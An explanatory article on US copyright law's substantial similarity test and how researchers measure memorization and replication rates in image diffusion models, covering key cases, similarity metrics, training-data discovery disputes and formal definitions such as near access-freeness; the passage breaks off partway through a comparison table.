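# Substantial similarity in US copyright law and the replication rates of image-generating diffusion models

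## What the legal test asks and what a replication rate counts

In US copyright law, substantial similarity is the degree of likeness between two works at which copying becomes unlawful. Courts apply the standard to one accused work and one protected work at a time. A replication rate is the share of an image-generating program's outputs, prompts or training images for which researchers find a close match between a generated image and a training image.

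The legal test and the replication rate are now discussed together because developers trained models such as Stable Diffusion on enormous numbers of pictures from the web, many of them under copyright, and these models sometimes produce a nearly unchanged copy of one. The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026) cites a survey that found more than 150 lawsuits by copyright owners against AI companies in the United States. Those suits generally challenge the copying done during training. An output can also infringe, and in that case the dispute is about how similar it is to the plaintiff's work.

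### What a plaintiff has to prove

On the usual formulation, a plaintiff must prove that she owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of her work. The second requirement contains two separate questions, which the Ninth Circuit's *Rentmeester v. Nike, Inc.* (2018) takes in turn. (The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states.)

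One question is whether the defendant's work derives from the plaintiff's, which is known as copying in fact. A defendant who made his picture without any exposure to the plaintiff's is not liable, however alike the two are. A plaintiff without direct evidence of copying can show access, which is a reasonable opportunity to see the work, together with likenesses that one would not expect from independent work. Some courts call these likenesses probative similarity, and they may lie entirely in parts of the work that copyright does not protect. The Congressional Research Service suggests that, for a picture from an AI program, evidence that the developer trained the program on the work might establish access.

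The other question is whether the defendant took too much protected expression. The Copyright Act excludes ideas and concepts from protection, so a defendant who copied only those does not infringe. The similarity must be in protected expression, and it must be substantial. Courts test for this in several ways, including the Second Circuit's ordinary observer test and the Ninth Circuit's paired extrinsic and intrinsic tests. The Congressional Research Service describes the standard as "difficult to define". A defendant who loses on all these points can still plead fair use, a separate defence. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) notes that the defendant bears the burden of proving it.

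### Idea and expression in one photograph

The photographs before the Ninth Circuit illustrate the line between idea and expression. In 1984 Jacobus Rentmeester photographed Michael Jordan, then a student at the University of North Carolina, for *Life* magazine. He put a basketball hoop on a grassy knoll, told Jordan to leap in a ballet pose called the grand jeté, and photographed him from below against a blue sky. Nike paid $150 to borrow transparencies of the photograph and soon afterwards hired its own photographer, who also shot Jordan outdoors, from below, leaping towards a lone hoop with the ball in his raised left hand. Nike later turned Jordan's outline in its own photograph into the "Jumpman" logo.

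Nike did not dispute that it had access to the photograph, and the Ninth Circuit found the two images similar enough in concept to presume copying. Rentmeester still lost. The court reasoned that copyright does not protect a pose by itself, even one as original as this. If another photographer had shot Jordan in the same pose from directly overhead, the photo would have looked little like Rentmeester's and would not have infringed. Rentmeester's copyright covered the particular combination of pose, camera angle, lighting, setting and timing in his image.

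The two photographs differed at that level of detail. Jordan's limbs are bent in Rentmeester's photograph, suggesting forward movement, while in Nike's they are straight and the movement is upward. Rentmeester's hoop seems out of anyone's reach, but Nike's is within Jordan's. Rentmeester's photograph has a grassy foreground and a low sun, while Nike's has no foreground and shows the Chicago skyline at dusk or dawn. Jordan is a small figure left of centre in Rentmeester's photograph and fills the middle of Nike's. The majority held that, because of these differences, neither Nike's photograph nor its logo infringed as a matter of law.

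The judges also said that if Nike's photographer had reproduced the details of the pose, a jury might have found infringement even though the background and lighting were different. One of the three judges, John Owens, dissented about the photograph. He agreed with the majority's account of the law but thought a jury should have had the chance to apply it. The majority conceded that "no hard-and-fast rule could be devised" for when similarity becomes substantial.

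Copyright protects specific works but not an artist's general style, so a picture that a program makes "in the style of" a living painter does not necessarily infringe copyright.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion and many of its competitors are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, set out the procedure. During training, a computer takes a captioned picture $x$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

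$$x' = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $a_t$ runs from 1, which leaves the picture intact, down to 0, which leaves only noise. The network receives the noisy image and a numerical version of the caption, and predicts the noise. The training program measures the error and adjusts the network's internal numbers (weights) to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this many times across the whole collection. To generate a picture, the network starts with pure noise and removes it in steps, using the user's prompt in place of the caption, until an image is left. Different starting noise normally gives a different image for the same prompt.

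Training is meant to teach the network general patterns, and the network could not store every picture in full. In a submission to the U.S. Copyright Office, the advocacy group Public Knowledge compared the 4 gigabytes of Stable Diffusion's weights with the roughly 80,000 gigabytes of images in the two-billion-picture version of LAION, the public collection used to train the model. That leaves about two bytes per picture. But this average doesn't show how the space is divided, and the network can retain some pictures in detail, which researchers call memorization. When Nasr and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz", it returned a near-identical version of a portrait of Lotz from the training set. The Copyright Office reasoned that the expression in the portrait cannot have come from a three-word prompt, so it must exist in some form in the weights.

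### The replication rate as a fraction

To say how often this happens, researchers test a batch of items and count the matches. In general form,

$$R = \frac{\text{number of items } x \text{ for which } \max_{t \in T} s(x,t) > \tau}{\text{number of items tested}}$$

Here $T$ is the set of training images, $s(x,t)$ is a score for the similarity between a generated picture $x$ and a training image $t$, and $\tau$ is the threshold above which the researchers call the pair a match. (If they measure distance instead, the inequality is reversed, because a smaller distance means greater similarity.) The researchers have to choose the score, the threshold and the unit to count, and each choice can change $R$ even if the model and its pictures stay the same.

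The simplest score is pixel distance, the square root of the average squared difference between two images' pixel values. Identical images score 0. The generated portrait of Lotz is 0.031 from the original, while re-saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02. But plain pictures are close to one another even when neither is a copy. When Nasr and colleagues used a strict limit of 0.05 to look for copies in models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of tiny photographs, nearly all the "matches" were blue skies and green landscapes. They switched to testing whether a picture was abnormally close to one training image compared with its other near neighbours. *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) similarly counts a picture as memorized if its nearest training image is less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

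Other scores compare lists of numbers that a neural network produces from each image. The best known is SSCD, which uses a network trained to detect copied images even after someone has altered them. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) used it alongside several rivals in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery*. They defined a generated picture as a replication if it contains an object identical to one in a training image, apart from minor variations, because they expected intellectual property disputes to be about objects. A score for the whole image handles this badly. Suppose a generated picture contains a car from one photograph and a tree from another. If its distance to both photographs is small, the distance between the two photographs must also be small, even though they have nothing in common. To catch partial copying, Somepalli and colleagues therefore also compared images piece by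 piece and kept the highest score. The two methods often returned different matches for the same picture.

Many studies count an SSCD score above 0.5 as replication, but the threshold varies. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) uses 0.7. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) uses 0.85, because photographs of early embryos all resemble one another and the 0.6 used in work on more varied pictures would have flagged too many. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) describes a score that averages the share of matches over several thresholds. This reduces the dependence on any single threshold, but somebody still has to choose the range. Somepalli and colleagues called the level of similarity needed for replication "subjective" and left readers to judge the borderline pictures for themselves.

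The choice of denominator affects the rate as much as either of these. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, trained a small diffusion model on 200 CIFAR-10 images and generated 500 pictures from it. Of these, 401 were copies, or 80% of outputs, but they reproduced only 128 different originals, or 64% of the training set. Rates can also be counted by prompt. In *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, a prompt counts as memorized if at least one of 20 generated images passes the threshold. If every prompt in a test produced exactly one copy in 20 tries, the rate would be 100% of prompts but 5% of outputs.

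With a large commercial model, the gap can be several orders of magnitude. The 94 training images that Nasr and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion by pixel distance amount to about one in 3,700 of the captions they tried, and about one in 1.7 million of the 160 million training images. The second fraction is uncertain because Somepalli and colleagues put the initial training set of the same version of the model at over two billion images. Neither fraction is an estimate for ordinary use, because Nasr and colleagues chose the captions of the most heavily duplicated images.

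### One pair or a population

In a lawsuit over an output, the plaintiff identifies one picture, $x$, and her own work, $t$, and the court compares them. To compute a replication rate, researchers search all the training images for the best match to each item tested, then count the replications across all the items. The rate does not show which $x$ replicated which $t$.

A low rate is therefore little help to a defendant whose picture is one of the matches. Whether the generated portrait of Lotz reproduces the original does not depend on how many of the 175 million other images in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues were copies. A high rate does not prove a plaintiff's case either. Four out of five outputs from the small model that Majhi and Bagchi trained were copies, but 72 of its 200 training images did not appear among the 500 outputs, so the owner of one of those 72 would have had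 no copy to show a court.

A match is also not necessarily an infringement. The portrait of Lotz carries a Creative Commons licence, which allows anyone to reproduce it on certain conditions. And the scores don't depend on which parts of an image copyright protects. In a pixel distance, each pixel of the sky behind Michael Jordan has the same weight as each pixel that shows the position of his legs. A picture that copied the exact details of Rentmeester's pose onto a new background might fall well short of a threshold for the whole image, but under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning a jury could still find that it infringed.

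More careful statistics improve the rate but don't turn it into a judgment on a particular pair of images. Majhi and Bagchi object that published memorization rates come without error bars, and offer an audit that controls the expected share of false alarms. They applied it to 61 images from MemBench, a benchmark of prompts that trigger copying in Stable Diffusion, and certified 36 as memorized, with at most 5% of those expected to be mistakes. That guarantee covers the list of 36 as a whole and doesn't extend to the single image a plaintiff would be suing over.

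## Proving that a work was copied at all

A plaintiff who sues over a single image must show that the defendant copied her work before she can argue that he took too much of it. Michael Skidmore, who held the rights to an instrumental called "Taurus", claimed that Led Zeppelin had copied it in "Stairway to Heaven". The guitarist Jimmy Page admitted at trial that he owned an album with "Taurus" on it, but denied knowing the tune. The jury found that he and the singer Robert Plant had access to "Taurus" before they created their song, but that the song was not similar to the original elements of "Taurus", so the band won. An enlarged panel of Ninth Circuit judges upheld the result in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), and complained that lawyers and courts too often use "substantial similarity" as shorthand both for whether the defendant copied the work and for whether he took too much of it.

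### Direct and circumstantial evidence

The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *17.1 Preliminary Instruction—Copyright*, gives a defendant's admission as an example of direct evidence. Few defendants admit to copying, so most plaintiffs rely on access and similarity.

The Ninth Circuit's *17.18 Copyright Infringement—Copying—Access Defined* requires a reasonable possibility, not just a bare one, that the defendant saw the work. A plaintiff can trace a chain of events linking her work to the defendant, for example through a publisher who dealt with both, or show that the work circulated widely. One fabric company succeeded because its design had circulated widely for four years in the Los Angeles fabric trade, where the defendants also worked.

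Posting a picture online does not prove that it circulated widely. In *Woodland v. Hill* (2025), a man who had posted photographs of himself on Instagram sued the musician Lil Nas X, and the Ninth Circuit held that he was only speculating that the musician had seen them. He needed to establish a reasonable chance that Instagram's algorithm had shown them to the musician. The court also declined to infer copying from the fact that he accused the musician of copying twelve photographs.

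Unprotected details can be evidence of copying, as when a street map repeats a misspelt name from a rival's map. The Ninth Circuit's *17.17 Copying—Access and Substantial Similarity* obscures this by telling jurors to infer copying from access and "substantial similarities" to the work's original elements.

A plaintiff with no evidence of access can still win in the Ninth Circuit if the similarity is "striking", meaning close enough to rule out coincidence, independent creation and a common source. Other courts require more. According to the outline *Copyright infringement basics*, the Seventh Circuit requires some proof of access, or some proof that the defendant did not take the material from elsewhere, such as the public domain. For example, a generated picture of the *Mona Lisa* might look exactly like a plaintiff's photograph of the painting only because both derive from Leonardo's original.

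Simple arithmetic shows how evidence of access and evidence of similarity combine, although courts do not calculate these probabilities. Suppose the evidence of access makes copying as likely as not before anyone compares the works. If the similarities are five times as probable after copying as after independent work, the odds of copying become 5 to 1, or about 83%. If access is only a remote possibility and the odds of copying start at 1 to 999, the same similarities raise the probability to only about 0.5%. To meet the civil standard of "more likely than not", the similarities would have to be about a thousand times as probable after copying as after independent work, which is roughly what "striking similarity" means.

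Independent creation is a complete defence. Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, access and substantial similarity create a presumption of copying, which the defendant can rebut. In a 1971 case about jewelled pins, the defendants had access to the plaintiff's pin, and theirs obviously resembled it. But the trial judge found that they had designed theirs independently, and the appeals court accepted that finding.

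A defendant who honestly believes their work is original can still be liable for copying. In *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976), a federal judge in New York accepted that George Harrison had not deliberately used the Chiffons' hit "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord". But Harrison had known the earlier song, and the judge held that he had infringed by copying it subconsciously. By the same reasoning, a developer can't escape liability merely because nobody at the company meant its model to reproduce a training image.

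### The inverse ratio rule

In 1977 the Ninth Circuit adopted the "inverse ratio rule", which required less similarity from a plaintiff with strong evidence of access, on the reasoning that such evidence makes copying more likely. The judges admitted that they could not quantify the rule, and they didn't make clear whether it lowered the similarity needed to prove copying or the similarity needed to make the copying unlawful. Later panels disagreed about how it worked. A panel in 2000 held that a plaintiff with weak evidence of access did not have to show more similarity. The *Rentmeester* panel in 2018 said that strong evidence lowered the similarity required and weak evidence raised it, but only for proving copying. The Second Circuit had rejected the idea in 1961 because, taken to its logical end, it would let a plaintiff with perfect proof of access win without showing any similarity.

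In *Skidmore*, the Ninth Circuit abandoned the inverse ratio rule, as most appeals courts that had considered it had already done. The judges objected that the rule gave extra protection to popular works, such as the television series *The Office*, just because they are easy to find. They also thought that access meant less and less online, where a plaintiff might establish it by a "trivial showing" that people could call up the work on demand. The MPA, the film studios' trade association, worried that plaintiffs would exploit this remark. It argued in *Gray v. Perry* that the judges were only pointing out the rule's faulty logic, not lowering the standard for access. The current jury instructions still require a reasonable possibility of access.

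The rule was partly sensible because, as the arithmetic above shows, better evidence of access reduces the similarity needed to make copying probable. That inference is still allowed after *Skidmore*, in which the judges said that access can be circumstantial evidence of copying but ruled that it "in no way can prove substantial similarity". So if a developer admits training on the plaintiff's photograph, the plaintiff has strong evidence of copying in fact, but must still show that the output shares as much protected expression with the photograph as in any other case.

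### Access to a training set

If a picture was in the training set, access does not have to be inferred, because the training program processed the picture. But access is weaker evidence of copying when so many owners can prove it. LAION-5B, the largest of the LAION collections, lists 5.85 billion images, and the owner of every image that a developer used from it can prove access in the same way. A court then has to rely mostly on similarity to tell copies from coincidences.

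LAION published its collections as lists of web addresses with captions and other details, so artists can search them before they sue. A listing does not quite prove that a work was used in training, since the developer may have filtered out the picture or found a dead link, but it can be enough to start a lawsuit. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a proposed class action by visual artists in California, the judge refused to dismiss copyright claims against the image-generation company Midjourney because the artists had plausibly alleged that their works were in the LAION datasets.

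Relying on LAION later limited the evidence those artists could obtain. They asked for all of Midjourney's training data, but Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros of the Northern District of California refused in *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Request for Non-LAION Training Datasets* (2025). She reasoned that their copyright claims covered only copying from LAION, and that they could not use discovery (the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial) to look for new claims. The artists also argued that they needed all the data to answer a fair use defence based on their works' small share of it. Cisneros replied that fair use concerns how much of the plaintiff's work the defendant took, not the work's share of the training data.

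Even when a developer hands over its data, the plaintiffs may struggle to use it. In the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), the artists said that Stability AI had given them access to about 100 terabytes in more than 260,000 objects, with no list of contents and nothing to show which files belonged to which model. Stability AI replied that it kept the data this way in the ordinary course of business. Another defendant, Runway, sent hard drives with more than 60 terabytes of LAION-5B. The artists also said they had difficulty finding a qualified machine learning expert willing to testify.

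Midjourney's full training set is not public, so Disney and Universal, who are suing the company in Los Angeles, used its outputs as evidence of copying. In the *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), they said there was "no question" that Midjourney had trained on their works, because it could not otherwise generate countless infringing images and videos. This is an argument from striking similarity, applied to many outputs.

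The studios will now be able to check Midjourney's training data. On September 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement on how Midjourney must hand it over, which PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) summarises. Midjourney must identify every place where it stores the image and video datasets used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model. It must then transfer a complete copy to cloud storage controlled by the studios' outside lawyers and experts, including captions, metadata and any embeddings it has kept. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent an image's content, so the experts could use them to look for near-duplicates as well as exact copies. Midjourney must also supply a list of contents and a declaration that it has left nothing out, sworn by a named person whom the studios can question. The two sides share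 the cost of transfer and storage. The artists in *Andersen* obtained much less, and they said Stability AI's production lacked such a list of contents.

A plaintiff who cannot get the training data can test the model's output instead. In *GenAI Confessions*, Bohacek and Farid (2025) gave models a starting picture along with a prompt and varied the "strength" setting, which controls how far the output departs from the picture. They found that the output tends to stay closer to the picture if the model trained on it. For each picture tested on Stable Diffusion, they generated ten versions at each of six strengths and kept the smallest perceptual distance from the starting picture at each strength. They then used a simple statistical classifier to predict from the six distances whether the model had trained on the picture.

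The main test used a version of Stable Diffusion further trained on 100 street photographs, and the classifier was about 85% accurate. When set to misidentify only 1% of unused pictures as training images, it correctly identified 74% of the used ones. It did better, at 90%, on 74 pictures that an older version of Stable Diffusion appeared to have memorized.

Error rates like these could matter in court. If a plaintiff starts with only a 2% chance that her picture was in the training set, a positive result from a test with a 74% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate would raise that chance to about 60%. But the test conditions were favourable. The pictures were either part of a small, recent round of training or ones that the model could already reproduce, and an ordinary picture among billions may be much harder to detect. The researchers saw the same pattern in Midjourney, but they tested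 only ten well-known images. In both that test and the test of memorized pictures, the comparison images came from other AI models, which may have made the two groups easier to tell apart.

### Whose access counts

Suppose a user types a general prompt, receives a near-copy of a photograph she has never seen, and prints it on T-shirts. She had no access to the photograph herself. The developer had a copy among billions of files, though perhaps no employee ever looked at it. The model, which cannot be sued, processed that copy.

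The Ninth Circuit instruction lets judges ask jurors whether the defendant had access to the plaintiff's work, or whether "whoever created the work owned by the defendant" did. The second wording would suit a company that sells an outside artist's design, and a court might extend it to a user who gets a picture from a developer's program. The user's dealings with the developer could also count as a chain of events linking her to the photograph. Both arguments would extend rules written for people, and how those rules apply to AI is not settled.

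The developer's access is probably enough to establish copying in fact, whether the plaintiff sues the developer or the user. Copying in fact concerns where the expression came from, which doesn't depend on what the user knew. Similarly, a book printed from a plagiarised manuscript is still a copy, even if the publisher acted in good faith and never saw the original. *Bright Tunes* doesn't fit the user's position, because Harrison had heard the song he subconsciously copied, while the user had never seen the photograph.

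Cohen (2026) notes in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that courts generally treat copyright infringement as a strict liability wrong, so a defendant's innocence is no excuse. He argues that this may be unjust to users of AI programs, who have no practical way to tell whether an output infringes. Some legal scholars think earlier cases might protect these users, because those cases require the defendant to have caused the copying in some meaningful sense.

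### Near access-freeness

Several researchers have tried to define copying by comparing two models, one trained on a full dataset and the other on the same dataset without the plaintiff's work. If both would produce about the same pictures with similar probabilities, the work had little effect on the model's output.

Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed the first definition of this kind in 2023 and called it near access-freeness. In the form that Cohen gives, $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces picture $y$ in response to prompt $x$, and $\text{safe}_c(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for a model trained without access to the copyrighted work $c$. The model is $k$-near access-free if, for every work, prompt and output,

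$$p(y\mid x) \le 2^{k}\,\text{safe}_c(y\mid x)$$

Adding up the probabilities of all the pictures that are substantially similar to $c$, a set written here as $S(c)$, gives

$$p(S(c)\mid x) \le 2^{k}\,\text{safe}_c(S(c)\mid x)$$

Suppose the safe model would produce something substantially similar to a certain photograph once in a million tries. If $k=3$, the real model can do so at most eight times in a million. If $k=20$, the limit on the probability is slightly above 1, so it rules nothing out.

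Vyas and colleagues also showed how to build such a model. A developer divides the training data in two and trains a separate model on each part, so any given work is missing from at least one model's training data. The final model favours pictures to which both models assign high probability. The guarantee is strong only for prompts on which the two models largely agree. If their probability distributions overlap by half, $k$ is at most 1, but the limit rises to about 10 if they overlap by one part in a thousand.

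The definition covers access and roughly measures the chance of independent creation, but it doesn't define substantial similarity, so someone else has to decide which pictures belong in $S(c)$. Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann also object to its treatment of access because, legally, a defendant who copied a work from the plaintiff cannot defend himself by saying he would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. If other copies of a photograph remain in the safe model's training data, that model might reproduce it 30% of the time, and the real model could then do the same even with $k=0$. To prevent this, a developer would have to find every copy and adaptation of every protected work, which several critics consider infeasible for collections taken from the web.

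Niva Elkin-Koren, Uri Hacohen, Roi Livni and Shay Moran raise a broader objection, that copyright cannot be "reduced to privacy". Privacy methods limit how much any single item can influence a model. Copyright law allows considerable influence, because anyone may take a work's ideas and style, and fair use sometimes permits taking expression as well. Cohen agrees with the principle but calls the objection a straw man, since he offers his mathematical guarantees as ways to limit risk, not as statements of law. His answer is fair for a developer who wants to be cautious, but a court that adopted one of these guarantees as its test for infringement could condemn lawful borrowing.

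Cohen constructs a model that meets a version of near access-freeness in which $k$ can vary with the prompt, but that returns a complete training work when given only the work's unprotected ideas. A user could ask for rhyming advice about going through life, coping with fear and loneliness and being in charge of one's actions, and receive the full text of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* Fixing $k$ at a small value doesn't prevent this kind of copying, because each answer can still leak a little information and a persistent user can piece together the whole training set. The definition therefore allows such copying, although Cohen's models are contrived and don't show that real ones behave this way.

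### The clean room

Cohen's alternative borrows the idea of a clean room from reverse engineering. A company gives engineers a description of what a rival's product does but keeps the product away from them. If their version is similar, it is an independent creation. In Cohen's mathematical version, the clean room contains a model trained without the plaintiff's work or anything derived from it. A user is "$\beta$-blameless" if, working in that room, she would produce something substantially similar to an excluded work with a probability of at most $\beta$. The training method gives clean-room protection if every such user has at most a small probability $\kappa$ of copying any protected work when she uses the real model. The bound $\kappa$ applies to all her use of the model, including a long series of prompts.

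He proves that a developer can achieve this with differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one item can change the probability of any result, roughly to a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. The training set must also contain no more than one item derived from any copyrighted work. If the training set gives access to $N$ copyrighted works, then approximately

$$\kappa \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\beta N$$

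With $\varepsilon=5$ and $N=200{,}000$, the multiplier is about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10% risk, which requires a $\beta$ of about three in a billion. (Cohen's illustration gives one in a million, which is looser than the formula supports.) He conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a $\beta$ between one in a million and one in a billion, so even the wedding toast requires a value near the low end of that range. A professional author who wanted a risk of one in a billion would need a $\beta$ far below it. Cohen describes the result as mostly of theoretical interest.

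His definition covers access and independent creation, and it is the only one in this group designed around the user who has never seen the work. It assumes substantial similarity. He deliberately departs from strict liability by making the definition depend on whether the user is to blame.

### Measuring the effect of one work

Man, Wei and Chen (2025), in *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy*, use the comparison to detect infringement by models rather than to protect users. By their definition, a model infringes a work if some set of outputs is far more probable with the work in the training data than without it. Retraining a large model without one picture would be very expensive, so they approximate the two cases. They train one copy of the existing model further on the picture and close variants of it, and train another copy to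 forget them. They then measure how far each copy's outputs differ from the original model's, correcting for changes on unrelated prompts. They call the result conditional sensitivity, and expect it to be larger for pictures that the original model learned from.

In tests on four models with pictures of faces, buildings and paintings, the method achieved an average AUC above 80%, meaning a randomly chosen "infringed" example would score higher than a randomly chosen "non-infringed" one more than 80% of the time. The method does not need the original training data, but it needs the model's weights, so a plaintiff could not use it on a closed service like Midjourney without a court order.

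This is evidence of copying in fact, and calling it "infringement" overstates it. The definition doesn't require any output to resemble the work, so a picture could qualify even if it changed only how the model renders a style or a type of building. The definition can also miss real copies. If the training set contains 300 copies of a photograph, removing one file changes almost nothing, even though the model may reproduce the photograph perfectly.

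Saha, Huang and colleagues, in *The Access–Similarity Lens*, avoid the problem by removing every training item that shares protected expression with the plaintiff's work. They treat access as a guessing game. The defendant flips a coin and trains a model either with or without those items. The plaintiff receives the model, her own work and the rest of the training data, and has to say which it was. Her accusation is persuasive if she detects real use often and rarely makes false accusations. If the developer used differential privacy with $\varepsilon=1$, covering all the items in question, a plaintiff who made false accusations 1% of the time could detect at most about 2.7% of real uses. A test that did better would show that the developer had overstated its protection. (Bohacek and Farid's 74% isn't directly comparable, because they averaged over different pictures and this game averages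 over repeated training runs for one work.)

In a separate game for similarity, the plaintiff tries to reconstruct the work from the model with limited prior information, such as the work's caption, and succeeds if the result falls within a chosen distance of the original. Saha and colleagues' games thus cover both access and similarity, but they test whether the model itself is a copy, not whether a particular output infringes. Saha and colleagues also leave the choice of distance and threshold to whoever applies the games, and acknowledge that a single measure can hardly summarise protected expression.

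Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, propose dropping similarity altogether, so that an output would infringe a work if the generator could not have produced the output without that work. They intend this as a change in the law, partly because current law lets AI programs imitate an artist's style. They show mathematically that if highly unusual works are sufficiently rare, nearly everything a generator can make eventually becomes permissible as the number of existing works grows, because no single work is essential any more. If very unusual works keep appearing, some outputs may continue to depend on them indefinitely.

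A simplified version of one of their models shows how far this is from current law. Each work is a point on a line, and a generator can make anything between two existing works, which are at 0, 1, 2 and 10. Without the work at 10, the generator could not go past 2, so under the model an output at 5 infringes the work at 10 even though it isn't close to any existing work. An exact copy of the work at 1 is permissible, because the generator could have made it by blending 0 and 2. A court would ask whether the copy had in fact come from the work at 1, and if it had, the possibility of blending 0 and 2 would be no defence.

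## The tests for substantial similarity

After a plaintiff proves copying in fact, a judge or jury must compare the two works and decide whether the defendant took too much protected expression. Neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has set a method for this, so the federal appeals courts have developed their own. The most influential of these courts are the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and the Ninth Circuit.

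Courts' procedures differ mainly in how much they leave to a jury. A judge can dismiss a case at the outset if the plaintiff could not win even if her account of the facts were true. After the two sides have exchanged evidence, the judge can grant summary judgment to either side if no reasonable jury could find for the other.

### The ordinary observer

The Second Circuit's approach goes back to *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946). The songwriter Ira Arnstein accused Cole Porter of plagiarising his music in "Begin the Beguine", "My Heart Belongs to Daddy" and other hits. The trial judge granted Porter summary judgment, but the Second Circuit reversed by two votes to one and sent the case to a jury, which found for Porter.

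The majority allowed musicologists to analyze the songs to help show whether Porter had copied. Whether any copying was unlawful depended on how much he had taken of what pleased lay listeners. The judges thought expert analysis irrelevant to that question, except as evidence of how lay listeners would react. They reasoned that copyright protected Arnstein's potential earnings, which came from the public liking his songs.

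Judge Learned Hand took a similar approach to pictures in *Peter Pan Fabrics v. Martin Weiner* (1960), a dispute over two ornamental patterns printed on dress cloth. The patterns differed in detail, but Hand thought that ordinary people would overlook the differences unless they set out to find them, and would see the same aesthetic appeal in both. He considered this enough for infringement, though he admitted that the test was vague and that courts would have to decide case by case.

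Under Hand's test, small alterations do little to help a copyist. But the result depends on how closely the observer looks, and a juror who has spent days listening to lawyers point out differences no longer looks at the pictures as a shopper would.

### Removing what copyright does not protect

An ordinary observer may also react to things that anyone is free to copy, such as a pose or a type of animal. For works that mix protected and unprotected elements, the Second Circuit therefore uses a "more discerning" observer, who tries to set the unprotected elements aside before comparing the works.

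In *Knitwaves v. Lollytogs* (1995), two clothing companies sold children's sweaters decorated with leaves and squirrels. Lollytogs wanted the court to compare only the elements that copyright would protect individually. The judges refused, because under that approach a painting could hardly be original if all its colours had been used before. They found infringement because Lollytogs had used the same two autumn symbols in much the same way, on very similar backgrounds and in almost the same colours. So the discerning observer ignores the idea of a squirrel on a sweater but still considers how the designer combined the squirrel with the other elements of the design.

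A more systematic version comes from a software case, *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). A programmer had left Computer Associates for Altai and taken code with him, which ended up in about 30% of an Altai program. When Altai's managers found out, they had other programmers rewrite those parts without seeing the old code. The court had to decide whether the rewritten program was still too similar in structure, and it set out three steps:

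1. **Abstraction.** The court describes the plaintiff's program at several levels, from its general purpose down to individual lines of code.
2. **Filtration.** At each level it removes ideas, features dictated by efficiency or by outside constraints such as compatibility, and material in the public domain.
3. **Comparison.** It compares what remains with the defendant's program, and considers how important any copied part is to the plaintiff's program as a whole.

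The rewritten program did not infringe. The judges also relaxed the *Arnstein* limit on expert testimony, since lay jurors can't read code. Courts have since used the three steps outside software, as the Tenth Circuit did for wooden dolls in 1996.

To apply abstraction to the Michael Jordan photograph from *Rentmeester*, a court would describe it at levels ranging from "a man leaps towards a hoop" down to the exact bend of each limb. In filtration, the court would remove the general idea and keep the specific combination. If it filtered each element separately, it would have almost nothing left, because a pose, a camera angle and a low sun are all unprotected individually. The result therefore depends on whether the court includes the arrangement in the comparison.

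### The extrinsic and intrinsic tests

The Ninth Circuit first faced this problem in a 1970 case about greeting cards, *Roth v. United Card*. Most of the elements the cards shared, including stock phrases, were unprotected by themselves, but the defendant had reproduced the combination of words, lettering and drawings. The judges found infringement because the cards were the same "in total concept and feel". Judge Anthony Johnstone argues in the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026) that the phrase originally referred to what courts now call the selection and arrangement of unprotected elements.

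The two-part test dates from the Ninth Circuit's 1977 decision in *Krofft v. McDonald's*, a suit by the makers of the children's television show *H.R. Pufnstuf* over the McDonald's character Mayor McCheese. In that decision, the extrinsic test was for similar ideas. Experts could help list and compare features such as subject matter, setting and type of artwork, and a judge could often decide the matter. The intrinsic test was for similar expression and depended on the response of an ordinary reasonable person, without expert help. The court upheld a verdict against McDonald's because the advertisements captured the show's total concept and feel, even though the characters' clothes, colours and mannerisms differed.

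During the 1980s, judges added theme, mood and other features to the extrinsic comparison. By 1990, when the court decided *Shaw v. Lindheim*, the extrinsic test covered nearly every identifiable feature of a work. The judges redefined it as an objective comparison of expression and the intrinsic test as a subjective one, and conceded that the intrinsic test had become "virtually devoid of analysis". Courts now also consider the arrangement of elements, which the intrinsic test was meant to protect, under the extrinsic test.

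A plaintiff has to pass both tests, and many fail the extrinsic one before the case reaches a jury. Rentmeester lost to Nike this way. The family of the journalist Ehud Yonay also lost this way, after claiming that the film *Top Gun: Maverick* infringed his magazine article "Top Guns". According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Yonay v. Paramount Pictures Corporation*, the Ninth Circuit found no substantial similarity in protected expression and no original selection and arrangement, and upheld the exclusion of the family's expert and the admission of the studio's. The family petitioned the Supreme Court in July 2026. According to the law firm Offit Kurman, they rely on a split between the Ninth Circuit, which requires dissection before any comparison of the works as wholes, and several other appeals courts, including the Second Circuit.

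| Test | Who compares | What they set aside first | Expert help | Decision without a jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary observer | Jury or judge, as a lay member of the audience | Nothing, formally | Mostly limited to copying in fact | Possible for either side |
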